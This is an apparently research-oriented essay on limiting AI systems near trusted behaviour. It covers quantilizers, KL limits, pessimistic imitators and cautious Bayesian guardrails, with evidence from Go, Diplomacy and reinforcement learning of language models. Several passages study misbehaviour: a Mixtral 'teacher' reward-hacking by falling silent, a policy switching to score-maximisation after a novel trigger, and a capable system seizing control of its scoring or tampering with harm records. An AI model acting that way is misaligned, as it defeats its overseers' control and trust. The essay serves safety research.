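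Developers of language models often use a KL limit instead. The KL divergence of a policy P from the base policy γ is

KL(P‖γ) = Σ P(a) ln[P(a)/γ(a)].

KL divergence, measured in *nats*, is the average natural logarithm of how many times likelier P makes the actions it takes than the trusted behaviour does. A quantilizer makes every action it can take 1/q times likelier (ignoring ties at the cut-off), so its KL divergence is ln(1/q). Playing move 37 every time gives a divergence of ln(10,000), or 9.2 nats. For best-of-n sampling, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 8.2 nats for 10,000 draws. Factors that multiply in a quantilizer's guarantee add in nats, so ten moves like move 37 total 92 nats and ten even-odds steps total 6.9.

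The formula for best-of-n can greatly overestimate the divergence from the base policy when that policy has few options. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example with two equally likely outputs. The divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n gets, because always choosing the better output only doubles its probability. A system's sample count is therefore a poor measure of how far it has moved from its base policy.

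*Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* explains that KL limits and quantilizers belong to the same family of limits. KL, at one end, restricts the average increase in log-likelihood, while the quantilizer, at the other, restricts the largest increase in likelihood for any single action. Only a restriction on the largest increase gives Taylor's guarantee.

The gap between them is large. Raising the chance of an action from p₀ to p, while leaving the relative odds of everything else alone, costs

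p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − p₀)] nats.

A KL limit of 9.2 nats, which is what it takes to play move 37 every time, would let a system instead take a disastrous action 71% of the time, even if that action had a one-in-a-million chance under the trusted behaviour. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence could take that action at most 1% of the time. A KL limit would have to be about 0.08 nats to give the same 1% cap, and the system could then play move 37 only about 2% of the time.

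### Where to put the cut-off

Everything so far concerns worst cases. How well a quantilizer performs in a particular case depends on how well the score tracks real value among the highest-scoring actions. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example in which a language model has three possible outputs.

| Output | Base probability | True acceptability | Reward |
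|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre answer | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Rare "hack" | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The base model's average acceptability is 0.743. A quantilizer with q = 0.51 drops the mediocre answer and nearly always gives the good one, which raises the average to 0.88. With q close to 1, it keeps too many mediocre answers and hardly improves on the base model. With q = 0.02, only the hack is left, and the average falls to 0.4. When a model is trained under a KL penalty instead, weakening the penalty also raises the average at first, to about 0.86, and then lowers it towards 0.4.

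A good cut-off exists here because many good answers score nearly as well as the hack. If every high-scoring output were a hack, no choice of q would help. Without knowing where the harmful actions begin, one also can't tell whether a given q is too cautious or too bold. This is a problem for finding novel solutions, which requires a very small q.

A very small q may not even improve results. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the effect of selecting more strictly on a flawed score depends on whether extreme errors are more common than extreme merit. If extreme errors are rarer, stricter selection keeps finding better options. As they become more common, the top scores increasingly reflect errors, and stricter selection first stops helping and eventually makes the results worse. This matters most in the search for an exceptional drug or plan, because that is a search among extreme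 scores.

### Language models as the base policy

A quantilizer needs a base policy that is safe to sample from many times. Nobody can write one down for open-ended tasks, so a model trained on human behaviour is the natural substitute. Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers this approach and concludes that quantilizing adds little. It starts with a language model prompted to describe how a good person would carry out a task. A single sample is about as safe and as capable as a random good person, who is unlikely to take over the world but also unlikely to solve quantum chemistry.

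Drawing many samples and keeping the best makes the output more capable by making it less typical, and Jermyn argues that this also makes it more dangerous. The best sample might come from the model imitating a brilliant biologist on their best day, or imitating a deceptive AI that pretends to be that biologist. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, because ten thousand samples provide only about 13 bits of selection and each further bit doubles the number needed.

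One reply to Jermyn's post was that quantilizers are meant to be safer than unrestricted optimizers, not safer than the models they sample from. It also suggested avoiding the computation that sampling requires by training a second model on the selected outputs, and considered an unsafe base model a more serious problem than the statistical trade-off. That seems right for mild selection, but finding a plan as unlikely as ten moves like move 37 would take about 10⁴⁰ samples, which is infeasible. According to a comment in Forethought's newsletter, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

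Prompting also weakens the guarantee. Carey pointed out in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) that a prompted language model is effectively a quantilizer whose q is the chance that a human would have written that prompt. If one human text in a million begins like the announcement of a cure, then prompting a model with such an opening can make harmful text up to a million times as likely as it is in ordinary human writing, even before anyone selects among the model's answers.

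### When the base policy is an imitator

A learned imitator also differs from the human it imitates, so limiting a system's KL divergence from the imitator doesn't limit its divergence from the human. Suppose a human never presses a certain button, and an imitator trained on limited data gives pressing it a 0.5% chance. The human's behaviour diverges from the imitator's predictions by only 0.005 nats, which is excellent by the usual measure. Yet a system that copies the imitator exactly, with zero divergence from it, has infinite divergence from the human, because it sometimes presses the button.

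Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this gap can be large in unfamiliar situations. They studied an idealised Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable hypothesis about how the human behaves. Shorter hypotheses start with more weight, and weight then shifts towards those that predicted the human's recorded actions well.

Suppose one hypothesis is that a doctor always follows the guidelines. Another is that the doctor follows them until the first patient with a blue wristband arrives, then does whatever maximises a recorded score. If no patient has ever worn a blue wristband, both hypotheses have predicted the data equally well. The second takes Δ more bits to describe, so its weight is lower by a factor of at most 2^Δ. Every hypothesis has a counterpart of this kind, so when the first blue wristband appears, the imitator must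 give score-maximising behaviour a probability of at least 2^(−Δ), even if the doctor would never behave that way.

A system with a KL limit to this imitator can exploit that probability. Switching to the score-maximizing behaviour adds at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats, to the KL divergence. If Δ were 20, that would be at most 14 nats. This bound holds however long the behaviour lasts, because once it starts, the imitator assigns a higher probability to its continuing. Ten unrelated steps as unlikely as move 37 add 92 nats, because the earlier steps don't make the later ones more likely. The limit is therefore loosest for behaviour with a short description, such as "get the highest score by any means".

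More training data hardly helps, because it affects the bound only by making the simplest event that hasn't happened yet harder to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this event's complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. A system under a KL limit could behave normally until something simple and unprecedented happened, and then depart from trusted behaviour. A sufficiently tight KL limit over its whole lifetime would still prevent this, but developers couldn't relax it much as their data grew.

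The theorem shows only that a nearly score-maximizing policy exists within the limit. Such a policy is dangerous if pursuing the score that hard leads to bad results. For example, Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that, for very capable systems, the surest way to a high score is to seize control of the scoring. The ideal imitator also cannot be computed, so they looked for a similar effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. A copy of the model played a teacher, and the original model wrote the student's replies. The teacher earned reward when those replies sounded positive. Its KL divergence from the original model could total no more than 10 or 20 nats over an episode of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

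With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so mutual silence was a simple way to keep collecting reward. The teacher used much of its KL allowance at the start of the episode, after which staying silent used almost none. With a limit of 10 nats, it shifted towards the same behaviour but less successfully. Yet 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps responding to a student with silence. When another language model compared transcripts, it preferred the original model's teaching to that of the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. The experiment supports the claim that simple, unhuman behaviour can use little of a KL allowance. It doesn't test whether the highest-scoring behaviour is usually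 simple, which the theory also assumes.

### A pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base policy, a change they describe as moving from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". Their *pessimistic* imitator keeps a set of hypotheses about the human that are plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. If an action has a probability of 20%, 5% and zero under three plausible hypotheses, the imitator gives it zero. If the set is wide enough, then with high probability it contains the true description of the human. When it does, the imitator gives no action a higher probability than the human would, so a KL limit to the imitator is at least as strict as a KL limit to the human.

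Where the hypotheses disagree, the action probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a human for help. The requests become rarer over time, in that the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum, but there could still be thousands in a million steps. They would tend to come in unfamiliar situations, where plausible hypotheses disagree, so the human would often have to supply the new idea. Cohen and colleagues accept that any such limit could hold back superhuman intelligence, and aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". Even that is some way off, because they know of no practical way to approximate the pessimistic imitator.

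A KL limit relative to an ordinary imitator can rule out novel solutions and still fail to ensure safety. If the imitator gave each move the probability that a human would play it, a plan certain to include three separate moves as rare as move 37 would use 27.6 nats. A limit of 20 nats would rule out that plan even if each move was harmless and brilliant, but the same limit did not prevent Mixtral's teacher from falling silent.

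## Experiments with game players and language models kept near their starting behaviour

Board games are the easiest place to measure what a system loses by staying near human behaviour. The rules of Go are an exact world model, so a program can play any line of moves to the end, however strange, and see who won. If a program that stays near human play does worse than one that doesn't, the difference can't be due to a world model that fails on unfamiliar moves.

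### Go with and without human games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that used no human games. It started with random moves and learned only by playing itself. Its neural network gives each move a probability and estimates who will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations guided by the network, and this search usually finds a much stronger move than the network would choose alone. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game, which makes the next round of search stronger.

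The researchers also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. The imitator played better at first and stayed better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero defeated it within the first day of training. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. That score is weak evidence of the effect of human data, because the older program also had a weaker design. When Silver and colleagues trained old and new network designs on the same games, each of two design changes added about 600 points on the Elo rating scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

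A fairer comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm and network design but started from human games and used some hand-built board features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, reached a rating of 5,185, against 4,858 for Master. By the usual formula, a 327-point lead means winning about 87% of games, and AlphaGo Zero won their match 89–11.

Master was free to depart from human play once it started learning from its own games. The 327 points therefore measure the lasting effect of a human start, combined with the effect of the hand-built features. A program that had to stay near human play throughout would probably have been weaker than Master. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute the program's strength to its being "no longer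 constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

A rule against moves that human games don't cover would have excluded those variations, so the constraint loss in Go is real and fairly large. But AlphaGo Zero never had to rely on a model far from its data. In its longer training run it played 29 million games, each with a definite winner, so its data covered the positions its play reached. The theorems about fixed data don't apply to a learner that can generate new data this way.

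### Staying near human play in chess, Go and Diplomacy

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, kept programs near human play. In chess and Go, they started from networks that imitate human players and added a short search of 50 simulations. The search raises the expected result but penalises departures from the imitation network, and one setting controls the strength of the penalty.

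With a well-chosen penalty, the programs became stronger and played more like people. In chess, the share of their moves that matched those of players rated around 1900 rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. In Go, the share that matched professionals' moves rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. With some settings, the programs won more than 90% of games against the plain imitator and still predicted human moves better than it did. When the penalty was too weak, they predicted human moves worse than the imitator.

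This doesn't contradict the AlphaGo Zero result, because Jacob and colleagues compared their chess and Go programs only with the imitators, not with an unconstrained engine. The imitators were also weaker than the people they copied. The one trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 plays hundreds of rating points below them, apparently because strong players plan ahead and a network that only copies moves doesn't. Much of the gain from search may come just from adding the planning that the imitator failed to learn. Still, a system can be far better than its base policy while remaining very close to it, so the strength of the base policy is a poor guide to how much the constraint limits performance.

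In Diplomacy, by contrast, staying near human play helped. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They all move at once, and a player needs support from others to get far. In the "no-press" version, players can signal to each other only through their moves. The scores in each game add up to 100%, so the average is 14.3%.

Jacob and colleagues built an agent that maximises its expected score minus λ times its KL divergence from an imitator of human players. With λ = 0.1, it predicted human moves as well as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than an unpenalised search. In a separate test against a mixed pool of agents, it averaged 32.9% and an unpenalised search averaged 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points, so the advantage might be partly luck.

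A penalty of 0.001 restricts very little. If scores run from 0 to 1, a gain of less than one percentage point in expected score is enough to justify an action as rare as move 37. A shortlist restricted the agent more. On each turn, every version of the search considered at most 30 actions per player, drawn from the most likely ones under the imitator. The "unpenalised" search was therefore also limited to human-like actions, so the experiment compares two degrees of closeness to human play and doesn't test an unrestricted search.

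Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) compared agents trained with and without human data in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. They trained two versions of an agent called Diplodocus by self-play with a penalty for departing from human play. Both versions entered a 200-game tournament with 62 people and DORA, an agent trained by self-play with no human data. Each game had one agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, the Diplodocus versions ranked first and third, with average scores of 27% and 26%, while DORA ranked 32nd with 13%. The error margins are too wide to prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people, but the gap between it and DORA is large.

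Starting from human play wasn't enough without the penalty. In a separate test among AI agents, one that began by imitating humans and then learned by self-play with no penalty scored 15%, only slightly better than DORA's 13%. Both versions of Diplodocus scored at least 28%. The unpenalised agents drifted away from human play as they trained and did worse against human-like opponents.

### Why human data hurt in one game and helped in another

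In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, some strategy won't lose on average whatever the opponent does. Self-play can approach that strategy without any knowledge of how people play. Diplomacy has no such strategy, since a player's success depends on what six others expect and whom they choose to support. Bakhtin and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to communicate only by talking to copies of itself. It would almost certainly not learn English, and it would be a poor partner for anyone who speaks it. DORA's method had reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy, so it became a handicap only when other people's cooperation mattered.

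In Diplomacy, the other players are part of the world the agent has to predict, and human games are the best data about them. Diplodocus used this data mainly to predict those players. When planning, it assumed that players stay near human play to varying degrees, but after the first turn it chose its own actions with a penalty of only 0.0001 for departing from human play. Human data thus reduced its selection loss by making its world model more accurate, while leaving its own actions fairly free. Plans that rely on other people's cooperation resemble Diplomacy because they also require predicting people, while the search for a mathematical proof is more like Go.

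### Outplaying the players it copies

Even a system trained purely to imitate people can sometimes outperform them. Jacob and colleagues report that the weakest Maia programs, which learn to imitate chess players of a given rating, seem to outplay those players when the programs favour their most likely moves. Zhang and colleagues studied this effect in *Transcendence* (2024), in which a chess model trained on weaker players' games outplays those players.

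This happens because players make different mistakes, which cancel out. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the right move, and the other 60% split evenly among ten bad ones. An imitator that plays each move as often as people do is right 40% of the time, but one that always plays the most popular move is right every time. But if the 60% all make the same mistake, the second imitator is always wrong.

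So the effect occurs only when the right choice is the most common one and errors vary from person to person. It also fades as the players improve. As Maia programs are trained on stronger players, their strength rises much less than the players' does, and the strongest program is clearly below its players' level except in very fast games, which leave little time for planning. Averaging can produce a whole game better than any in the data, which is a kind of recombination, but it can never find a move that hardly anyone plays.

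### Language models and pass@k

Developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method a little like self-play, to improve language models at mathematics and programming. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks which are correct, and training makes the correct ones more likely. The method starts from a *base model*, which was trained mostly to predict text. The base model acts as a base policy even if no rule keeps the trained model close to it.

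A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in principle it can produce any text. In practice, a correct answer is useful only if it turns up within a realistic number of attempts. Researchers measure this with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 2.5% with 256 attempts and 56% with 8,192.

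Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. One experiment followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training and tested it on problems it hadn't trained on.

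| Training steps | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On a set of 51 programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model hadn't but missed four that the base model had solved.

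Yue and colleagues concluded that this training makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, without giving it new ways of reasoning. By contrast, they found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, raised the success rate at every number of attempts they tested.

### Why the trained model stays close

The runs in the table above had no KL penalty, so no explicit limit was holding the model near its starting point. The likelier cause is that a model can learn only from successes it happens to produce. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out the arithmetic for a common training method. The model writes a group of answers, each with a reward r of 1 if correct and 0 if not. Each answer then gets the weight

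(r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards + a tiny constant),

and training makes answers with positive weights likelier and those with negative weights less likely. If every answer is wrong, each reward equals the average, so all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With eight attempts at a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 tries, this happens more than 99% of the time.

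AlphaGo Zero didn't have this difficulty. Every game of Go has a winner, so even random play provides a training signal, and its search kept finding better moves than the network would have chosen. Yue and colleagues add that there are vastly more possible texts than Go moves. A language model needs its base model's tendencies to produce sensible text, and those tendencies then limit what it explores.

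In the one test that Yue and colleagues ran, a small KL penalty made the narrowing worse. Success with one attempt stayed about the same, but success within 128 attempts fell greatly. The usual KL penalty is meant to keep a model close to its starting point, but it treats gaining and losing rare solutions unequally. Making a 1% option certain adds 4.6 nats to the penalty, while eliminating it adds only 0.01. So the penalty does little to preserve rare solutions, though it strongly discourages making any one of them common.

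In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a similar loss at the level of words. Ordinary training gradually eliminates unlikely uses of words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Encouraging randomness in general made performance collapse sooner, because it also promoted irrelevant words. The researchers instead penalised the model for eliminating unlikely words that still seemed plausible in context. With this change, a model with 14 billion parameters averaged 60.2% on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.7 points more than earlier methods. This gain in accuracy doesn't show that the model solved problems its base model couldn't.

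### Questions gained and lost

The most detailed count comes from Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*. They gave each base model and its trained version the same questions and the same number of attempts, usually between 1,024 and 8,192, and recorded which questions each solved at least once. One trained model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, came from an unusually long training run designed to keep the model exploring. It solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the base model did.

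Losses exceeded gains for every model tested. In the six comparisons of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, newly solved questions made up at most 2% of the trained model's successes. The last two columns below divide the published counts by the number of questions each model could have gained or lost.

| Trained model | Gained | Lost | Share of the base model's failures gained | Share of the base model's successes lost |
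|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 36 | 163 | 4.3% | 6.4% |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 48 | 175 | 5.7% | 6.8% |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 28 | 56 | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 26 | 86 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 8 | 23 | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 16 | 23 | 3.5% | 0.9% |

These shares make the result look less one-sided. The base models had already solved at least three-quarters of the questions, which left many more to lose than to gain. All four larger models gained a bigger share of the questions that the base model had failed than they lost of those it had solved. But the gains are still small, since this training produced solutions for between 2% and 6% of the questions that the base model had failed.

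Chance accounts for some of the gains and losses, because a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts may succeed in one test and fail in the next. But chance alone should produce roughly as many gains as losses, and ProRL-1.5B-v2 had 3.6 losses for every gain.

ProRL often made large gains on problems that the base model could already solve with enough attempts. On a hard graph-colouring task, it solved 96% of the questions with one attempt, against 12% for the base model, but with 2,048 attempts both solved all of them. A constraint that limited a system to solutions its base model can eventually find would have allowed that entire gain. On a task that involves counting legs, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt, against 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30%, against 40%. On three other tasks, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts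 tested.

Wu and colleagues also trained one base model in two ways on the same set of problems. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of questions the model could solve within 256 attempts on four of six benchmarks, while fine-tuning on worked solutions reduced it on none. On Minerva, a benchmark of technical problems, the reinforcement-learning version solved 41% with one attempt, compared with 36% for the fine-tuned version. With 256 attempts, it solved 55%, compared with 67% for the fine-tuned version and 63% for the base model. The narrowing therefore comes from this kind of training and is not a fixed property of the base model.

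Training on one subject can also narrow what a model can do in another. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, trained models on mathematics and then tested how well they followed instructions about the form of an answer. On one benchmark, the success rate on a single attempt rose by 6.5 points, but the share of prompts on which the model succeeded at least once in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 points.

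By contrast, training on instructions made models start mathematical answers with a bare result instead of working step by step, and they could then solve fewer problems. The biggest changes came in the first word or so of an answer, and most of the choices that training made more likely were already among the base model's top three. A few had been rare. At the start of answers to competition problems, the trained models' new top choice had an average probability of 1.9% in one base model and 0.4% in the other. Each setting had only one training run, on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the exact figures could change in a repeat.

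### Is a correct answer enough?

Lucky guesses can inflate a base model's pass@k score. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of producing the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. The pattern also held in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Guessing therefore can't explain the whole effect, though six problems is a very small sample.

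Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, made the test stricter by counting a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with its trained version. The base model caught up by the usual measure, as before, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead by the stricter one on AIME 2024 and 2025, all the way to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 problems are the better evidence because they appeared after the base model's training data ended. The difference was small on two easier benchmarks, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

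Another language model, with 8 billion parameters, judged the reasoning. Wen and colleagues had it check each solution several times and confirmed some of its verdicts by hand, but they acknowledge that it makes mistakes. With 1,024 attempts per problem, even occasional mistakes could affect the results.

They also prove that training a model on correct answers alone makes sound reasoning more likely on average, provided that sound reasoning leads to a correct answer more often than unsound reasoning does. But the proof assumes that each group of attempts contains both successes and failures, so it doesn't apply to problems that the model never solves, which matter most for novelty.

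The developers of ProRL argue that the training can expand what a model is able to do. According to Wu and colleagues, they hold that the narrowing appears in subjects where the base model was already well trained, and that other subjects leave room for substantial expansion. Wen and colleagues report that the developers found new patterns of reasoning after long training, while acknowledging some loss by pass@k. Four of ProRL's eight authors later co-wrote *The Invisible Leash*, whose count partly supports the developers' view, since 39 of the 48 questions gained by ProRL-1.5B-v2 were outside mathematics.

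Part of the disagreement is about what should count as new. If training raises the chance of a solution from one in 100,000 to one in ten, the base model could always have produced it, but its users were unlikely to see it. Recombination can produce changes this large. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the base model gets each one right one time in five, so that it completes the whole solution about once in 10 million attempts. If practice on easier problems raised its success at each step to 90%, it would complete the solution 35% of the time. The whole solution would be new by any of these tests, even though each step was well within the base model's reach. Researchers can't distinguish this from a new way of reasoning by counting solved questions, because the counts don't record the steps.

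### Getting past the limit with a little help

Cai and colleagues tested a way to help the model solve problems that it never solves. They gave it 256 attempts at each training problem to find those near the edge of its ability. They then picked 20 problems, half just inside the edge and half just outside, and trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to them before returning to reinforcement learning. They did this three times, finding the edge again each time.

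Across five starting models, this raised the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. A few dozen solutions from outside were therefore enough to considerably extend what the model could solve, which fits the theoretical case for collecting new data over extrapolating from old data. But the teacher could already solve those problems, or at least explain them. No such teacher exists for a problem that nobody has solved, so the model would need easier problems that lead towards it or some other source of partial success.

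### From small models to frontier systems

The models in these experiments have between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of this training stop at 32 billion because of the cost. A model of any size learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. But a better base model fails completely on fewer problems, and a laboratory with more computing power can make more attempts at each. Yue and colleagues also suggest that models could get further by acting over many steps and learning from the results, whereas the models they tested gave a single answer and received a single score. The small models therefore provide good evidence of how the limit arises but poor evidence of how much it restricts a frontier system.

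The benchmarks also limit what these experiments can show, because someone already knows the answer to every question in them. They can show whether training takes a model beyond its base model, but not whether it takes the model beyond what people know. A base model might very rarely produce a proof that no person has found, and training that only made such a proof more frequent would still yield a discovery. AI systems have solved open mathematical problems, so a model limited to what its base model can produce is not necessarily limited to what people know.

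This limit is a by-product of how the models learn, not a safety measure. It excludes solutions because they are rare, whether or not they are dangerous. The trained model can still produce a harmful answer that the base model gives fairly often, and a flawed checker could make that answer more common. Developers also don't want the limit. Cai and colleagues and Huang and colleagues were both trying to weaken it, and a constraint meant to keep a system safe would have to withstand the same pressure.

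## Experiments with agents blocked by a cautious world model

A guardrail allows or blocks an action based on its predicted consequences, not on how often a trusted agent would take it, so it can allow a very strange plan if the world model clearly predicts that the plan is safe. How much novelty it rules out depends on how it handles actions with uncertain consequences.

### Trusting the most worried theory

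In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) designed a guardrail for cases where nobody knows which theory of the world is correct. They compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories that all fit the data, only one of whom is right. If the committee averages its members' estimates of harm, low estimates from the wrong members can pull the average below the true risk. Using the highest estimate avoids this, because the right member's estimate can't be higher.

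A large enough committee will always include someone who predicts disaster, so the guardrail has to drop implausible theories. Like the Bayesian imitator described earlier, it gives each theory a prior probability and updates on the data. Rank the theories from most to least probable, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. The theory in place n stays if

p_n ≥ α × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_n).

The guardrail takes the highest estimate of harm among the theories it keeps, and rejects the action if that estimate exceeds a threshold. With α = 1, it keeps only the most probable theory (ignoring ties). With a smaller α, it keeps more. Here is an invented example with a threshold of 10%.

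| Theory | Probability | Probability divided by running total | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 | 1% |
| B | 25% | 0.29 | 2% |
| C | 10% | 0.11 | 5% |
| D | 4% | 0.04 | 30% |
| E | 1% | 0.01 | 90% |

With α = 0.05, theories A to C stay, the highest estimate is 5%, and the action goes ahead. With α = 0.02, theory D also stays, and its estimate of 30% blocks the action. The weighted average over all five theories is 3.7%, so a guardrail that used this average would allow the action, even though D or E might be right.

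If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail never underestimates the true risk of any action. Misleading evidence can lower the true theory's probability, but the chance that it ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. If it never falls that low, the true theory always stays on the list, so the highest estimate is at least as high as the true risk.

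The data don't have to be independent samples, so the guarantee covers an agent whose own actions affect what it sees. But the true theory must be among those considered, and the guardrail must calculate the probabilities exactly. Bengio and colleagues list as open problems how to efficiently estimate these probabilities and find the theory that predicts the highest risk of harm.

### Why overcaution affects new actions most

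The guarantee limits underestimates of risk but not overestimates. Limiting overcaution is the first open problem on the paper's list, because some simple theories can fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions.

A theory might combine textbook chemistry with the claim that the first drug with a certain new ring structure will cause a fatal epidemic. No data can contradict that claim until someone makes such a drug. The hypothesis about the blue wristband survived in the same way.

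Suppose every extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability, and the true theory takes K bits. The guarantee then requires α to be below δ × 2^(−K). A copy of the true theory with an untested disaster added, which takes d more bits to describe, keeps 2^(−d) times the true theory's probability until someone tries the action. Once the data have given the true theory most of the probability, the copy still passes the test for any d up to about K. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits, the guardrail has to take into account almost every untested disaster that takes up to 1,000 bits to describe. Familiar actions don't have this problem because past experience has already refuted the copies that predict disaster from them.

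The same property can also protect against tampering. Bengio and colleagues consider one theory in which a signal shows that harm has occurred and another in which it shows only that someone has recorded harm. The two fit the data equally well as long as the recording works. A guardrail with a small α keeps both theories, so if tampering counts as harm, it can block the first attempt to tamper with the record, although it has no more experience of tampering than of the new drug. An agent could ask a mentor about such cases, but the agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) is safe partly because its optimizing policy doesn't trigger any given simple event until a mentor has done so.

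### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested several guardrails on a *bandit*, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among "arms" with unknown payoffs, like a row of slot machines. Each of the ten arms had a known subset of ten features. A hidden list determined which features added a point to an arm's average reward, and each payoff included random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent started with all 1,024 possible hidden lists equally probable and updated those probabilities after every pull. It chose arms partly at random, favouring those with high expected rewards.

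If a payoff exceeded a fixed limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. An episode also ended after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejected every arm. The researchers compared four kinds of guardrail across 10,000 episodes, at various thresholds for the chance of an explosion.

| Guardrail | Estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | From the true hidden list | Almost no deaths at strict thresholds, many at 10% |
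| Averaging | Weighted average over all theories | No deaths at strict thresholds, frequent deaths at looser ones |
| Cautious, α near 0 | Highest among many theories | Rejected almost every action, so few deaths and little reward |
| Cautious, α near 1 | Highest among very few theories | Rarely rejected an action, so frequent deaths |
| Single cautious theory | From the theory with the highest probability times predicted harm | About as conservative as α near 0 |

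A 10% threshold is dangerous even with perfect knowledge, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk give a 93% chance of death. With α near 1, taking more risk increased reward up to a point, but at the 10% threshold early deaths started to reduce it. Intermediate values of α did about as well as averaging, and sometimes led to more deaths and less reward.

The first pull shows why a small α blocks so much. The limit is about 4.1 points. Averaged over all 1,024 theories, an arm with four features has about a 7% chance of exploding, but under the theories in which all four features add to the reward, the chance is about 45%. With a 10% threshold, the averaging guardrail therefore allows this arm and the cautious one rejects it. If the cautious guardrail rejects every arm, the episode ends before the agent can learn anything that would correct the guardrail.

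The guarantee applies only at small, cautious values of α. The true list has a prior probability of 1 in 1,024, so α has to be below about 0.001 for any guarantee, and below about 0.00005 for 95% confidence. With a large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of arms that had a 50% chance of exploding, and its overestimates were mostly for less dangerous arms.

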